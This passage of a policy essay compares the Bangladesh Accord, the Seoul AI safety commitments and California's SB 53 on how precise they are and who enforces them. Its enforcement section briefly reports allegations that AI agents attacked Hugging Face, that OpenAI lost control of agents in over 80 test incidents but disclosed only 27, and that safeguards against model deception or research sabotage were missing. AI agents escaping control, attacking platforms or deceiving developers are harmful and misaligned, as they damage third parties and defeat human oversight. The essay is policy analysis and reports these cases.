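The two global union federations still used the clause in 2016 to bring cases against two brands at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague, which kept the brands' names confidential. They alleged that the brands had not made suppliers finish repairs on time and had not negotiated terms that made the repairs affordable. The brands argued that the unions had not met the conditions for going to arbitration, but the arbitrators rejected that argument in September 2017.

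Both brands then settled. The terms of the first settlement, in December 2017, are secret. In January 2018 the other brand agreed to pay $2.3 million, of which $2 million was for repairs at more than 150 factories and the rest for a union fund that supports workers. Because of the settlements, no arbitrator has decided what "financially feasible" means. But the cases show that a union could make a multinational pay for neglecting its suppliers. The unions brought only two cases, although the Accord had more than 200 signatories. This could mean that most brands complied, or that arbitration was too slow and expensive for the unions to use often.

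### The brands' own programme

Gap, Walmart, Target and other mostly North American companies refused to sign the Accord and started the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety in July 2013. Like the Accord, the Alliance inspected factories, published results and dropped suppliers that didn't make repairs. But unions were not parties to it, so they could not take a member to arbitration.

There was good reason to doubt a programme controlled by brands. In *Rules without Rights*, Bartley studied company codes and certification in Indonesia and China and concluded that private rules on land and labour had mostly failed to produce meaningful sustainability or fairness. One of his examples is Yue Yuen, the world's largest maker of athletic shoes. After years of audits for its Western customers, it had replaced toxic glues and set up counselling rooms. But in 2014, more than 40,000 of its workers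 went on strike after discovering that it was not making legally required social insurance payments.

The repair figures don't show that the Accord did better, however. When its first term ended in May 2018, the Accord reported that factories had completed about 85 per cent of the repairs identified in its first inspections. The Alliance reported 93 per cent when it closed at the end of that year. The two figures are hard to compare because each programme counted its own repairs, the Accord covered far more factories, and some factories supplied members of both. The Alliance may also have worked harder because it was being compared with the Accord. Still, arbitration was clearly not the only thing that could get a factory repaired, since both programmes could cut off a factory's orders.

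The Accord and the Alliance differed more for the brands than for the factories. A brand that neglected its duties had to answer to unions under the Accord, but mainly to other brands under the Alliance.

### Who was missing, and how the Accord grew

Factory owners had to carry out the repairs and could lose their customers if they didn't, but they did not sign the Accord and had seats only on an advisory board. Some of its terms were meant to protect them financially. Brands could negotiate better prices with them, offer loans or pay for the renovations directly, and had to maintain orders with their main suppliers for two years if this was commercially viable.

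Factory owners later gained more influence. The 2018 agreement committed signatories to hand the work over to a national body. The RMG Sustainability Council, established in June 2020, includes owners, brands and unions, and now runs the inspections, training and complaints system in Bangladesh. The Accord was able to adopt strict terms without the owners' consent, but it needed their cooperation to last.

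A small group founded the Accord, and brands that had no part in drafting it joined later on the same terms.

| Agreement | Brands and retailers |
|---|---|
| 2013 Accord | 40 at first, 220 by July 2015 |
| 2018 Transition Accord | More than 190 |
| 2021 International Accord | More than 175 in its first year |
| 2023 International Accord | 300 by September 2026 |

The agreement expanded to Pakistan in December 2022, after what the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre calls a decade-long campaign. By September 2026 its signatories were buying from more than 2,000 factories with over 3.4 million workers in the two countries, according to the International Accord. The latest version took effect in November 2023 for three years and renews automatically for another three. Atle Høie, who leads one of the union federations, told Just Style that the Accord had been "instrumental in making the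 garment industry safer". He has an interest in defending the agreement, but brands have continued to sign it after seeing it enforced.

Engineers broadly agree on what a safe staircase is, so the Accord's drafters could refer to existing building standards and leave the details to an inspector. They also limited the Accord to fire and building safety in one country, and did not attempt to set wages or working hours.

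### The Seoul commitments

AI companies have fewer agreed engineering standards to refer to. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists them, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, the Chinese developer Zhipu and a state research institute from the United Arab Emirates.

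Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. According to the copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, the framework has to set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable and explain how the company will stay below them. Each company also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it can't stay below the thresholds.

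This is a drastic promise, and the document also says it should be possible to assess whether a company has crossed its thresholds. But each company sets its own thresholds, as under the EU code. The companies can also change their approaches if they explain why, and can withhold commercially sensitive details. The text calls the commitments voluntary and provides no inspector, complaints procedure or penalty. Campaign groups, unions and the public are not parties, and the companies only have to explain how, "if at all", they involve them.

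There was already some reason to doubt voluntary commitments. Four developers had agreed at the previous summit, at Bletchley Park, to let governments test models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report that three of them had not given Britain's AI Safety Institute pre-release access by late April. Asked whether voluntary commitments were enough, the British government replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

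The list later grew to twenty companies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve published frameworks in 2025, so about two-fifths of the signatories had not published one, though this was the simplest commitment to check. The French nonprofit SaferAI scored those twelve against 65 criteria, largely drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries, and gave them between 8 and 35 per cent. The scores measure how good the documents are by SaferAI's standards, but not whether the companies follow them, which is much harder for an outsider to find out. In 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, which by then could violate California law.

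Several defenders of the Seoul commitments did not expect them to be enough by themselves. Yoshua Bengio, who later helped write the EU code, welcomed them but said they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, hoped they would lay a foundation for national laws. Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI expected them to speed up shared standards and help the public judge individual companies.

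The published frameworks gave legislators something to build on. California's lawmakers noted that frameworks had become industry practice among major developers, but that not all of those developers reported consistently or in enough detail. The Seoul commitments also reached companies in China and the Gulf that had not signed the EU code, though commitments are easy to extend to other countries when no one enforces them.

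### California's expert report

California's first attempt at such a law, a 2024 bill called SB 1047, would have created a state board with the power to adopt regulations for the most advanced models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, then asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace to advise him on governing AI.

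They produced a draft in March 2025 with twenty colleagues, nearly all from the same three institutions. It listed 24 outside reviewers, most of them academics. The group then invited wider feedback and received about 60 written responses, compared with 354 for the EU code's first draft alone. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) took no position on any bill. It recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies publish information about their models and others can check it. The group considered third-party evaluations, whistleblower protections and reports of harmful incidents important for this.

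A small group of experts could agree on these principles without campaigners or companies at the table, but it had no control over what happened to them in the legislature. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists how the new bill, SB 53, changed "to address opposition concerns":

- It lost a requirement for independent audits from 2030.
- The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million.
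- The revenue above which a developer faces the full duties rose from $100 million to $500 million.
- Whistleblower protection no longer covered contractors.
- Assessments of the risks from models that companies use internally became confidential.

*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to tech industry lobbying. The committee noted that the latest amendments had appeared in print only the week before, so some groups might not have had time to update their positions. Thirteen experts controlled the EU code's text to the end and kept outside evaluation as the default, while the California researchers gave up control when they handed in their report, and the audits were dropped.

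### A law that enforces a company's own promises

Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a large developer as one that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and has annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework, review it every year and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including danger thresholds, outside assessment and the security of its models. A company that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change.

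The law also sets some duties directly. Developers must publish a report with each new model. They must disclose critical safety incidents to the authorities within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. They may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident of certain kinds could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

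Only the attorney general can sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the maximum penalty per violation is 0.2 per cent of revenue, compared with a maximum of 3 per cent under the EU's AI Act. A single penalty would matter little to the leading companies, which are much larger, but a company could commit several violations.

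Under California's law, unlike the Seoul commitments, a company can be punished for breaking its own framework, but the law doesn't require the framework to be strict. Suppose one company promises that outsiders will test every new model before release, and another promises to consider outside testing where appropriate. If each releases a model that only its own staff have tested, the first has broken the law and the second has probably complied. Advertisers avoided similar liability by never claiming to follow the Do Not Track standard. California's developers have to publish a framework, but they can reduce their liability by promising less in it.

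Defenders argue that this flexibility is deliberate. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, warn that regulating early may lock in ineffective policies, while regulating late may leave society exposed. They argue that because companies have much of the expertise, the law should make them disclose their methods, and lawmakers should use that evidence to write better rules later. They accept that California should go beyond SB 53, and that it needs more capacity to evaluate models and better information about incidents. Some of them also worked on the 2025 report, so they are partly defending their own design. The vetoed bill is a stronger argument for their position, because the regulatory board it proposed was never created.

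SB 53's design has also spread. New York and Illinois have passed laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Federal law could still override SB 53, which does not apply where a conflict with federal law pre-empts it.

SB 53's whistleblower rules cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments that narrowed eligibility. An engineer outside the safety team who notices a breach has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which the act leaves in place.

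### The first year of enforcement

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk, and that its framework required special safeguards at that level against deception or research sabotage by the model. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not seem to have them in place. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the point in the model's safety report.

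This is a weakness of letting developers write their own rules. A company that drafts an unclear rule can wait to explain what it meant until it knows which reading suits its new product. The Midas Project could not take the dispute to court because only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, whereas a union under the Accord would not have needed anyone's permission.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a subpoena of OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026) and sued the company on 16 November. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), he alleges that about 700 AI agents attacked the platform over two and a half days, and that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control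 of agents during testing but disclosed only 27 to the public.

The claims that Xinhua lists rest on older California law. They are that OpenAI broke the state's ban on unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices, which carries a penalty of $2,500 per violation, and that its conduct is a public nuisance. No penalty under SB 53 had become public by early December 2026.

The text of SB 53 suggests why older laws were more useful. Three of its four kinds of critical incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm, but the Hugging Face hack exposed five customer datasets. The fourth covers models that deceive their developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, which would be hard to prove. The legislature had narrowed some of these categories to incidents that cause actual harm. Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change how it works and give up any profits from the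 alleged violations, but SB 53's penalty section provides only for fines. He could still argue under SB 53 that OpenAI broke its framework or misled the public about it.

OpenAI disputes the case. A spokesman says in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major lab has identified, and that OpenAI has since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. The court has not yet tested either side's account.

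### Precision, enforcers and coverage

| | Bangladesh Accord | Seoul commitments | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote it | Unions and brands | Governments and AI companies | Legislators, after an expert report |
| Precision | Fixed dates and shares of production; an inspector specifies the repairs | A deadline for publishing a framework; each company sets its own limits | Fixed dates for reports; each company sets its own limits |
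| Who can enforce it | Any signatory, including unions | Nobody | The attorney general |
| Coverage | Garment suppliers of the signatories | Signatories in several regions | Large developers, whether they agree or not |

Of the three, only SB 53 binds companies that never agreed to it. Walmart could stay out of the Accord, and any AI company could ignore the summit in Seoul, but a large developer covered by the California law must publish a framework. But the law requires less of each company than the Accord requires of a brand. The Accord shows that companies may sign a demanding agreement if refusing looks worse than signing, though it took a disaster that killed over a thousand people to make refusing look worse.

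The number of drafters doesn't explain these differences. The Seoul text probably had the narrowest group behind it, since it committed only the companies that agreed to it, yet it is the only one of the three without an enforcer. The Accord's drafters included unions with members inside the factories, who wanted strict rules and insisted on the power to enforce them. AI companies faced no equivalent opponent in the drafting of the Seoul or California texts, and the thousand participants in the EU code never got a contract they could sue on.
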